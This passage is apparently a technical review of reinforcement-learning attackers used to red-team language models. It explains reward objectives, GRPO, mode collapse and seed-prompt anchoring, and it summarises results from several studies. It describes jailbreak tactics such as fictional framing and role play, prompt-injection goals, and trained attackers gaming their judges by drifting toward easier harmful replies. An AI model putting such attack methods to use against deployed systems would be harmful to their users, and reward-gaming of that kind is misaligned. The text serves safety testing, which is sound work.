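# Anchoring reinforcement-learned attackers to seed prompts: does it keep attacks diverse?

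## What is red-teaming with reinforcement learning, and what does it mean for attacks to collapse?

Red-teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses before others find them. People first did this by hand, and many still do, but writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive, and people miss things. At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model to write test questions. A chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. One way they generated questions was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the seminal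 work in RL for automated red-teaming, and the basic loop has hardly changed since.

The *attacker*, a language model, writes a prompt, and the *target*, the model under test, replies. The *judge*, a classifier or another language model with a rubric, scores how harmful the reply is. An RL algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely, and the cycle repeats. This requires only the target's replies, not access to its internals. Some systems also train the target, which is then usually called the *defender*. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), alternates between updating the attacker and the defender, and rewards the defender for safe replies to attacks and helpful replies to harmless requests.

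A single attack that always works is of limited use. It shows testers only one weakness, and if safety trainers use it as training material, the defender practises against only one trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. Training against it cut the defender's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 18.8% to 4.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike those it had trained on, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect that the narrow attacks explain the gap, but they did not run the comparison with a more varied attacker that would settle the question.

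An attacker's output *collapses* when it shrinks during training to a few high-reward attacks. One proposed solution is to give the attacker a fixed text, called a seed prompt, as the starting point for each attempt. Whether that could work depends on what causes the collapse.

### What the attacker maximises

The standard objective has two terms:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

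Here $\pi$ is the attacker, treated as a probability distribution over prompts $x$, and $r(x)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply. (Targets usually sample their replies, so strictly $r(x)$ is an average over replies, as written in *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026).) The second term penalizes the attacker for drifting from its starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average, over the attacker's own prompts, of the logarithm of $\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

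If $\beta$ is zero and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, an attacker that writes the same successful prompt every time earns an average reward of 1, and so does an attacker that writes ten thousand different successful prompts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point about RL with yes-or-no rewards in general. All distributions that always succeed receive the same reward, however repetitive or varied they are. Graded rewards are worse for diversity, because if one prompt scores even slightly above all others, the unique optimum is to write only that prompt.

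Flatness shows that a single attack *can* satisfy the objective, but not that training will end there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that it will. Suppose two attacks work every time, the attacker writes the first 6% of the time and the second 4% of the time, and everything else it writes fails. The average reward is 0.10, so each of the two beats the average by 0.90. Under plain gradient ascent, the push on an attack is that margin multiplied by the attack's current probability, which gives 0.054 for the first and 0.036 for the second. The more common attack gains more at each step, so its lead keeps growing even though both attacks work equally well.

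This idealised model makes a single choice from a list of outcomes and is updated with exact gradients. A real attacker produces all its prompts from the same weights, so their probabilities rise and fall together. The feedback also depends on some attacks failing. As the success rate approaches 100%, the gap between a successful attack's reward and the average shrinks to zero, and so does the update. Still, the model explains why an attacker might narrow even without a quirky judge or bad luck in sampling.

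The KL penalty is the classic countermeasure, and on paper it does the job. For any $\beta$ above zero, one distribution maximises the objective:

$$\pi^{*}(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

With yes-or-no rewards, every successful attack gets the same boost, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the successful attacks keep the proportions they had in the starting model. This is about as much diversity as possible without going beyond the starting model. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected reward and treat the penalty as only resisting it. Given this formula, "inevitable" seems too strong once the penalty is in place.

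There are two catches, however, and the first arises when rewards differ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole strategies and derives how large the reward gap must be, relative to $\beta$, for one strategy to make up nearly all of the optimal mix. For example, if a strategy makes up 10% of the starting model's attacks and gets an average reward of 0.9, while all others get 0.6, its share of the optimal mix is 69% with $\beta=0.1$ and 98% with $\beta=0.05$.

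The second problem is that a real network cannot reproduce the ideal distribution exactly, so training has to choose among imperfect ones. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them successful, where the ideal distribution gives the successful outputs probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate stays close to that distribution and succeeds 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98% of the time. The second candidate scores higher once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, because its five extra percentage points of success then outweigh its much larger drift from the starting model. Lowering $\beta$ to get a stronger attacker therefore also weakens the penalty for repetition.

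### The trade-off as first observed

Perez and colleagues had already run this experiment in 2022. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, as both the attacker and the basis for the target chatbot. A smaller classifier judged whether replies were offensive, and the reward rose steeply with the probability it assigned to a reply being offensive. Besides RL, they tried asking the original model for questions (zero-shot), showing it a few questions that had worked (few-shot), and fine-tuning it on such questions (supervised). RL started from the supervised model. The RL loss combined the KL penalty, with weight $\alpha$, and the reward term, with weight $1-\alpha$. They added the penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing to a single high-reward output.

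| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | Distinct three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| RL, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| RL, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| RL, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

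Self-BLEU measures how much an attacker repeats its wording. It compares each attack with the attacker's other attacks using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share. Here, each question's score was its highest BLEU score against a sample of 1,000 others.

Every gain in success came with a loss of variety, but the losses were uneven. With the strongest penalty, $\alpha = 0.4$, RL produced questions about as effective and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.35 doubled the success rate and raised Self-BLEU by more than 27 points. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept repeating one hypothetical question that reliably drew out an offensive answer. Three settings against one chatbot cannot show at what penalty variety drops sharply in general. The success rates are of historical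 interest only, since 2022 chatbots lacked most of the safety training that came later.

### GRPO in one group of eight

Many recent attackers train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching models mathematics. Earlier RL methods usually train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network. It has the model produce a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. If the group's rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of output $i$ is

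$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The KL penalty sits in the loss as a separate term.

For an attacker, the input is typically one harmful goal. Suppose it writes eight attacks on that goal. Two that wrap the request in fiction and one that uses role play succeed, while five plain requests fail. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The formula ignores how an attack succeeded, so the role play gets the same advantage as each fictional framing. But because two of the successes use fictional framing, that tactic gets twice as much total reinforcement as role play, which is a small example of the rich-get-richer feedback.

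Suppose all eight attacks fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero. The same happens when all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with $k$ successes out of $G$ attacks, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The update is largest when half the attacks succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail, because there is then no contrast between successes and failures.

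Unanimous groups are common. If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attacks is unanimous with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$ (Bay and Yearick), which is 66% for eight attacks at a 5% success rate. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a Microsoft experiment with sixteen attacks per goal, only 39% of groups carried any signal at the start of training, but 89% did by the end. *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and samples more until the batch is full.

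That saves computation but doesn't make the attacks more varied. If the attacker has found one attack that always works for a goal, all eight attempts use it and succeed. The reward then doesn't push the attacker in any direction, including towards a second attack.

### Goal, tactic and wording

Attacks can be diverse in three ways, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish them. They can differ in *goal*, the harmful thing they ask for; in *tactic*, the way they ask for it, such as fictional framing, role play or a change of format; or only in *wording*. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built the system in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* around the distinction between goals and tactics. They observe that hijacking a car and laundering money are separate goals, and that a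 model that refuses to help with one may still help with the other.

Self-BLEU works at the level of wording. A paraphrase with few words in common with the original looks like a new attack. *Mean pairwise embedding distance* tries to get closer to meaning. A separate model turns each attack into a vector $e_i$ (an embedding), placing texts with similar content near one another, and the score for $n$ attacks is the average distance over all pairs:

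$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

$D$ reflects both tactic and wording, and to some extent attack length, when it is computed among attacks on the same goal, but it mostly reflects the goals when it is computed over attacks on many goals.

*Goal coverage* is the share of goals, or of risk categories, for which the attacker produces at least one successful attack. *Attack success rate* (ASR) has two versions that papers do not always distinguish. Per-attack ASR is the fraction of attacks that succeed. Best-of-$k$ ASR, or ASR@$k$, is the fraction of goals for which at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, so it is the same as goal coverage with $k$ tries per goal. ASR@$k$ rises quickly with $k$, and an attacker that succeeds on 30% of independent tries will succeed on about 94% of goals within eight tries.

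An invented example shows how these measures can mislead when used alone. An attacker writes eight attacks on each of ten goals. All eighty use the same fictional template, paraphrased each time, and nearly all succeed. Goal coverage is 100%, and self-BLEU looks respectable because of the paraphrasing. In embedding distance, two attacks on the same goal are 0.10 apart and two attacks on different goals are 0.50 apart. Only 280 of the 3,160 pairs share a goal, so the pooled average is 0.46. A far better attacker, whose attacks on the same goal are 0.30 apart, has a pooled average of 0.48. That difference would be too small to distinguish from noise, but a defender that learned to recognize the first attacker's template would stop that attacker completely and might barely slow the second.

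Real runs show similar gaps between measures. In all three of Tava's training runs, ASR@8 rose from between 0.15 and 0.23 to 1.00, so the attacker could succeed on every goal on the evaluation list. Meanwhile, the mean distance between attacks on the same goal fell from about 0.23 to 0.14. A near-duplicate check with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95 flagged only 13% to 21% of attacks, but Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below such a threshold. Beutel and colleagues had run into this problem two years earlier. Their goal-conditioned attacker did well on the usual diversity metrics, and they noticed how few tactics it was using only when they read the attacks.

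## How is an attacker anchored to seed prompts, and what can anchoring do in principle?

An attacker trained only on the judge's score chooses both what to ask for and how to ask for it. Anchoring removes the first choice. For each attempt, the training program draws a seed prompt from a list and gives it to the attacker to turn into a working attack. The seed constrains the attacker more if it is also used in the success test or in a separate reward for fidelity, or if it specifies the tactic as well as the goal.

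### How tightly the seed binds

The weakest form of anchoring only puts the seed in the attacker's input. Tava's setup is close to this. The attacker's instructions name one harmful behaviour and describe the exercise as an authorised safety evaluation, but include no descriptions or examples of tactics. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no bonus for staying near the seed.

With a general-purpose judge, such an attacker could earn full reward while ignoring its seed. Given a seed about money laundering, it could ask for insults instead, if insults are easier to get. A success test written for the seed prevents this. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a criterion for each goal and a judge model estimate the probability that the target's reply meets it. Tava's runs also have this protection, because their judge, the HarmBench classifier, checks the reply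 against a named behaviour.

A fidelity reward goes further and scores the attack itself. Beutel and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attack and an example attack in the attacker's input. This takes little compute, but embeddings reflect wording and format as well as meaning. An attack that keeps the goal but changes the format may therefore lose reward, which can discourage tactics that a tester wants to see.

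Matching intent avoids that problem, though the match can be very loose. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless seeds, and it earns a bonus if a classifier gives the rewritten prompt the same harmful or harmless label as the seed. An attacker could turn every harmful seed into the same harmful request and still earn the bonus every time.

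A judge that reads both texts can be more exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a judge to score how faithful each attack is to its goal, then multiply the rest of the prompt's quality score by the result, so an attack that abandons its goal gets nothing from that part of the reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule. Its attacker writes two attacks for each seed, and a judge picks the winner. A faithful attack beats an unfaithful one regardless of how the target replied. If both are unfaithful, the winner is random, so training doesn't consistently favor either one.

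How the fidelity score is combined with the success score matters as much as what it measures. Suppose one attack succeeds completely (1.0) but abandons its seed (fidelity 0), while another succeeds partly (0.3) and stays faithful to its seed (fidelity 1.0). If the total reward is success plus half of fidelity, the first attack gets 1.0 and the second 0.8, so training favours drift. If the total is success times fidelity, they get 0 and 0.3, so training favours the faithful attack. Liu and colleagues add their reward terms, while Beutel and colleagues multiply theirs so that the attacker can't neglect any one of them, but warn that totals close to zero hurt training.

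Finally, the seed can specify the tactic. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built at NVIDIA that uses two kinds of seed text for each goal: specific examples of the goal, and methods for disguising a request, such as translating it into a less common language. The reward has three levels, for output with no readable attack, a failed attack and a successful attack. In principle this is the strongest form of anchoring, but only the input steers the attacker towards the tactic, because the reward does not depend on whether the attacker used the disguise it was given.

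### Where the seeds come from

Some seeds come from human red-teamers. Beutel and colleagues took conversations from a dataset in which people had tried to draw unsafe replies out of Anthropic's models, and had a language model turn each into a goal and a success criterion. That gave them 5,000 seeds for training and 654 for testing. Few of these human attempts would still work unchanged, but they are used only to give the attacker varied goals, and it learns through RL how to achieve them.

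Benchmarks are the easiest source of seed prompts. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). Tava set aside 286 of them for training, and each run used a panel of 96 that stayed the same throughout. Bullwinkel and colleagues also drew their harmful goals from AdvBench. To keep their defender from learning to refuse everything, they added harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes some resembling harmful ones.

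Padmakumar and colleagues started from a taxonomy of failures. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, in which each probe tests for one type of bad behaviour. This let them include goals that ordinary content-safety datasets barely cover, such as leaking data. A large Qwen model then wrote specific examples, disguises and scoring rubrics from a description of each goal, giving 36,220 training inputs.

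Language models can also write the goals. For prompt injection, where the attack is hidden in a web page or other outside text that the target reads, Beutel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for varied goals and ended up with 4,664 training examples. Lists like this are easy to extend, but their variety depends on the model that wrote them.

A list can contain fewer distinct goals than entries. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) reports that 24 of 500 AdvBench entries ask for instructions for making a bomb. An attacker trained on the raw list practises that goal 24 times as often as a goal that appears once, and the repetition inflates any coverage score that counts entries. By contrast, the 100 harmful behaviours in *JailbreakBench* (2024) are all distinct. Of these, 55 were new and the rest came from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition.

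### What a seed list can guarantee

The following derivation uses basic information theory to show how much variety seeding can protect. It is meant to explain the mechanism and is not a published finding about attackers.

Let $S$ be the seed and $A$ the attack, described by its goal and its tactic and ignoring its exact wording. The entropy $H$ measures variety in bits. If all options are equally likely, $n$ options have an entropy of $\log_2 n$, so eight options give 3 bits. Attack variety then splits into two parts:

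$$H(A)=I(A;S)+H(A\mid S)$$

The mutual information $I(A;S)$ measures how much an attack reveals about the seed it came from. It is high when different seeds lead to different attacks and zero when attacks don't depend on the seed. The conditional entropy $H(A\mid S)$ measures how much attacks from the same seed vary.

Training for reward puts pressure on the second part. If one attack per seed works at least as well as any other, the objective gives no reason to keep the others, and $H(A\mid S)$ can fall to zero. All remaining variety then has to come through the seed. An attack cannot reveal more about the seed than there is to know, so $I(A;S)\le H(S)$, and therefore

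$$H(A\mid S)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad H(A)=I(A;S)\le H(S)$$

Once the attacker produces only one attack per seed, its attacks can be no more diverse than the seed list. Tava's panel of 96 goals would allow at most 6.6 bits. Duplicate goals lower the limit. If the 24 bomb-making entries count as one goal and the other 476 entries are all different, an even draw from the 500 gives 8.75 bits instead of 8.97, the same as an even draw from about 429 distinct goals.

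Fidelity sets a lower bound on the entropy of the attacks. If every seed has its own goal and every attack keeps the goal of its seed, anyone can identify the seed from the attack, so $I(A;S)=H(S)$ and $H(A)$ is at least $H(S)$. A weaker bound holds even if the goal can't always be recovered. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, and a reader who sees only the attack can name the goal of its seed 90% of the time. Fano's inequality then guarantees that $I(A;S)$ is at least 2.25 of the possible 3 bits. Liu and colleagues' label match guarantees much less, because a label with two values carries at most 1 bit. An attacker could match every label and still lose everything else about the seed.

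However, the floor applies to attempts, not successes. A faithful attacker may aim at all eight goals and achieve only five. Fidelity keeps it trying for the difficult goals but doesn't help it achieve them.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under the KL penalty gives some probability to every action that was possible in the starting model, so the penalty keeps $H(A\mid S)$ from reaching exactly zero. That probability can be tiny when rewards differ. If four tactics start out equally common, and one succeeds every time and the others 80% of the time, a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.02 lets the entropy fall from 2 bits to 0.002. A tester who drew a thousand attacks would probably see only one tactic.

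### Eight goals and four tactics

Suppose the seed list has eight equally likely goals, four tactics are available, and every attack works. The attacker could end up in any of these states:

| What the attacker does | $I(A;S)$ | $H(A\mid S)$ | $H(A)$ | Goals covered | Tactics in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all four tactics equally on every goal | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Uses one tactic on every goal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
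| Uses one tactic per goal, but different tactics for different goals | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Ignores the seed and uses all four tactics on the same two goals | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Always writes the same attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A tester wants the first row, which has 5 bits of variety. An attacker that settles on one tactic loses 2 of those bits but still covers every goal, while one that drifts to a single attack loses all 5.

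Total entropy can't distinguish the three states in between, which all have 3 bits. Splitting the total identifies the attacker that ignores its seed, because all of its variety is in $H(A\mid S)$. But the split can't distinguish an attacker that uses one tactic for all goals from one that uses different tactics for different goals, because both rows contain 3 and 0. These two attackers would give a defender very different training, since the first shows it one tactic eight times and the second shows it four tactics, though never two on the same goal.

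To tell the second and third rows apart, a tester has to pool the attacks across goals and look only at their tactics. The entropy of the tactics is then 0 bits in the second row and, if each tactic serves two goals, 2 bits in the third. Within each goal, the entropy is 0 in both rows. A complete evaluation therefore needs to measure goal coverage, the mix of tactics across all attacks, and the mix of tactics within each goal.

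Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, applied the same identity to the written reasoning of AI agents trained by RL on tasks such as planning and web navigation. They found agents whose reasoning varied from sample to sample but hardly depended on the input, which they named *template collapse*. The entropy measures that developers usually monitor cover only $H(A\mid S)$, or its equivalent for reasoning, so they don't detect template collapse.

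Their test for it would also suit attackers. For each piece of reasoning, they calculated its probability under every input in the batch, then counted how often the true input gave the highest probability. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignored its input would score about 1.6%. One of their estimates of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the entropy measures had weak negative correlations (−0.11 to −0.14). For an attacker, a low score on this test would be a clear sign of drift, but a high score would be weaker evidence of fidelity, since an attack can repeat a distinctive phrase from its seed and still contain a different request.

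### What GRPO compares

Whether an attacker moves towards easy goals depends partly on which attacks the algorithm compares with each other. Suppose seven of eight attacks succeed on an easy goal, and only one of eight succeeds on a hard goal. If the algorithm scored all sixteen against their common average, each success would get +1 and each failure −1, so the scores would total +6 for the easy goal and −6 for the hard one. An attacker free to choose its own goals would learn from those scores to drop the hard goal.

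GRPO scores each goal's attacks only against one another. The successes on the easy goal get +0.38 each and its one failure gets −2.65. On the hard goal, the single success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Both groups sum to zero, so the easy goal has no direct advantage over the hard one, and the rare success on the hard goal scores seven times as much as each success on the easy one. Bullwinkel and colleagues use several rewards and standardise each one within each goal before adding them up. They then rescale the sum across the whole batch, but every goal's total stays at zero. Paulus and colleagues get a similar effect by comparing two attacks on the same seed. Liu and colleagues use an algorithm that standardises scores over all the attacker's attempts in a batch, so easy seeds can have a direct advantage over hard ones.

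Comparing attacks within each seed can still reward drift away from the seed's goal, and only the judge can prevent this. Suppose the one success on the hard goal came from an attack that asked for something easier. A general-purpose judge would reward it, and GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the batch, which would speed up the drift. If the judge checked for the seed's own goal, the same attack would count as a failure. All eight attacks would then have failed, and the attacker would learn nothing from that group's rewards.

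Wang and colleagues give a reason to worry about such groups. They found that the gradient from the task reward shrank for inputs where all attempts earned similar rewards, while the gradients from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed about the same size. They argue that when these two terms dominate the updates, the model gradually depends less on its input. For attackers, this argument seems more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty, because the penalty pulls the attacker back towards a starting model that presumably follows its instructions, including the seed. Wang and colleagues propose training only on inputs with widely varying rewards. In red-teaming, that would drop the goals on which every attack fails, which are where coverage most needs improving.

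### Why the winning tactic spreads

Comparing attacks within a seed does not preserve the variety of tactics. When two tactics both work, the more common one still gets more reinforcement, as fictional framing did in the earlier group of eight. Much of this narrowing should happen while the attacker is still learning to succeed, because updates shrink as the success rate nears 100%.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a toy model with three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated on one of them even when the model began with equal probabilities, and chance in the early samples determined which one. They also point out that a solution too rare to appear in most groups gets almost no reinforcement and is unlikely to recover. In a group of eight attempts, a tactic the attacker uses 1% of the time has less than an 8% chance of appearing. Their analysis omits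 the KL penalty, which would slow the process.

If every seed had its own attacker, the damage would stop there. Fiction might win on one goal and role play on another, as in the third row of the table. Paulus and colleagues rely on this independence when they prove that their game has a unique equilibrium. They treat the attacker as a lookup table in which each seed's entry can be optimised separately.

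A real attacker uses the same weights for every seed, so what it learns on one goal can change which tactic it uses on another. Suppose its preference for a tactic on a given goal is the sum of a general preference, shared by all goals, and a preference specific to that goal. Fiction wins on six of the eight goals and role play on the other two, and each win adds one point to both kinds of preference for the winning tactic. On a goal where role play won, role play has three points, two general and one specific. Fiction has six points there, all from other goals, so the attacker will tend to use fiction on that goal too.

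If fiction fails against the target on those two goals, the failures will make the attacker use it less there, and the attacker can learn to treat the two goals differently. If fiction works on them too, even somewhat less often than role play, the correction is weak and may come only after role play has become too rare to sample. Shared weights should therefore reduce variety most when the target has one weakness that applies to almost every goal.

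They can also help, because a tactic too rare to show up on one goal may show up on others. Each of Tava's training batches contained 96 goals with 16 attacks each, or 1,536 attacks, so a tactic used 1% of the time would appear about fifteen times per batch. Shared weights also let an attacker use tactics learned on easy goals against hard ones, which is a large part of why training on many goals at once is worthwhile.

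Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that narrowing spreads between inputs in this way. They trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics questions and counted the different answers each model tried on questions it had not yet solved. The models tried fewer than before training. A question with no correct attempts provides no reward signal, so the number should not have fallen if the models learned each question separately. Song and colleagues conclude that the models became less varied on the questions they could solve, and that this carried over to the ones they could not. Different answers to a mathematics question are only a rough stand-in for different tactics. In a more closely related case, Liu and colleagues observed that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used similar patterns on different seeds.

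If these arguments are right, attacks should stay spread across the goals on the seed list, even late in training, when the judge or a fidelity reward enforces each seed's goal. If only the attacker's input contains the seed and the judge accepts any harmful reply, attacks should drift towards the harmful replies that are easiest to get. In both cases, tactics should narrow within each goal, because GRPO reinforces whichever tactic is already winning there. The same few tactics should also turn up on unrelated goals, because all the goals share one set of weights. Seeds that also assign a tactic should slow this narrowing only to the extent that the reward depends on the attacker using that tactic.

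## Does anchoring keep attacks spread across many harmful goals?

Anchoring seems to keep attacks spread across goals when the judge checks for each seed's own goal. When a general harm classifier provides some or all of the reward, attacks tend to drift off their goals. One seeded attacker trained this way collapsed despite also having a fidelity reward. The most detailed evidence comes from Beutel and colleagues, who tried the same design on two tasks. For prompt injection, they judged success only by a criterion written for the seed's goal. For unsafe content, they averaged that criterion with a general classifier.

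### How the OpenAI attacker learned

The target was GPT-4 Turbo and the attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5, so the success rates don't carry over to current systems, but the comparisons between rewards are still useful. Each attacker started from a model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks. The attacker's input contained a goal and an example attack, which often just stated the goal.

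The reward multiplies four terms:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{fidelity}}\times R_{\text{style}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

For prompt injection, $R_{\text{success}}$ is the judge's score on the goal's criterion. For unsafe content, it is the average of that score and one from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text. The fidelity term passes the similarity between the attack and its example through an S-shaped curve, which maps 0.90 to 0.82 and 0.65 to 0.27. The length term penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

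The single-step attacker writes one attack per goal and has no style term. The multi-step attacker writes five in a row. After each one, it receives a message reporting whether the attack worked and asking for a different one. The fidelity term applies only to the first attack, and the style term only to the later ones:

$$R_{\text{style}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\bigl(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\bigr)$$

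Here $p_T$ is the new attack and $p_t$ an earlier one, so the score depends on the earlier attack that most resembles the new one. With ordinary embeddings, the attacker could score well by changing its goal. To prevent this, Beutel and colleagues found the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and removed those directions from each attack's embedding, which should leave mostly style. They also trained a multi-step version with ordinary embeddings for comparison.

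Beutel and colleagues used two RL baselines for unsafe content. Ordinary RL used only the Moderation API and the length penalty, and the curiosity baseline added rewards for differing from recent attacks. Prompt injection had no such baselines, because no general classifier can tell whether a target has followed an arbitrary injected instruction. They trained three copies of each attacker and had each copy write ten attacks in a row for every held-out goal.

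| Task | Attacker | Distance between attacks | Distance in style | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Before RL | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2 |
| | Single-step | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 32 ± 10 |
| | Multi-step, ordinary embeddings | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 42 ± 4 |
| | Multi-step, style embeddings | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 35 ± 3 |
| Unsafe content | Before RL | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
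| | Ordinary RL | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 96 ± 5 |
| | Curiosity | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69 ± 42 |
| | Single-step | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89 ± 5 |
| | Multi-step, ordinary embeddings | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86 ± 9 |
| | Multi-step, style embeddings | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79 ± 13 |

They grouped attacks by their position in the sequence of ten, so the distances are between attacks written for different goals. The first column is therefore a reasonable but rough measure of how well the attacks stay spread across goals.

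On prompt injection, the single-step attacker kept almost all of its spread across harmful goals. Its success rate rose from 2% to 32%, while the distance used to measure spread fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. On unsafe content, ordinary RL cut the spread from 0.24 to 0.02, while the single-step attacker kept a little under half of the original spread.

Ordinary RL apparently had the seeds too, since Beutel and colleagues say this baseline differed only in its reward, and they list its attacks under individual goals. Yet it wrote the same question about a cybercrime in a film for two unrelated goals, one about running someone over and one about stirring up conflict. If it did see the seeds, they had no visible effect when the reward didn't depend on them.

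### Success on the wrong goal

The success rates for unsafe content are based only on the Moderation API, so any harmful reply counts, even if it doesn't match the seed's goal. Beutel and colleagues also scored the same attackers by each goal's own criterion. By that measure, ordinary RL succeeded 0% of the time, the curiosity baseline 1%, the single-step attacker 15% and the multi-step attackers 3%. So at most about a sixth of the harmful replies the single-step attacker elicited matched its seeds' goals.

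They suggest that satisfying both judges at once was too hard, so the attacker mostly optimised for the Moderation API. This is likely because the reward averages the two judges' scores. An attack that drifts to a topic that always gets a harmful reply, but never meets the seed's criterion, scores 0.5 every time. An attack that stays on its goal and satisfies both judges when it works has to work more than half the time to score higher on average. For some goals, even a successful attack may score only 0.5. For example, a reply that gives away someone's home address could fully meet its criterion without the Moderation API flagging it.

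The fidelity term shifts this balance. If the drifting attack has a similarity of 0.65 to its example and the faithful one has 0.90, the drifting attack scores about 0.13, and the faithful attack has to work only 16% of the time to score higher. On a well-defended target, even 16% may be out of reach at the start of training. Multiplying the two judges' scores would give the drifting attack a score of zero. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an option that would change how the attacker learns. One risk is that the attacker would get almost no reward until it could satisfy both judges.

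A general judge can also make goal coverage look perfect. Ordinary RL wrote more or less the same question for every goal, yet its success rate under the Moderation API was 100% when only the most effective of the ten attacks for each goal counted.

Giving the judge a success criterion for each goal reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safety filters on a bank's AI systems. Their judge reads the selected goal and its criterion, and is supposed to reject any violation that belongs to a different goal. They still found hand-checked cases where the judge credited an attack with breaking the intended policy when it hadn't. They did not estimate how often this happens, so goal coverage figures from a model judge alone could be too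 high by an unknown amount.

### Removing the fidelity reward

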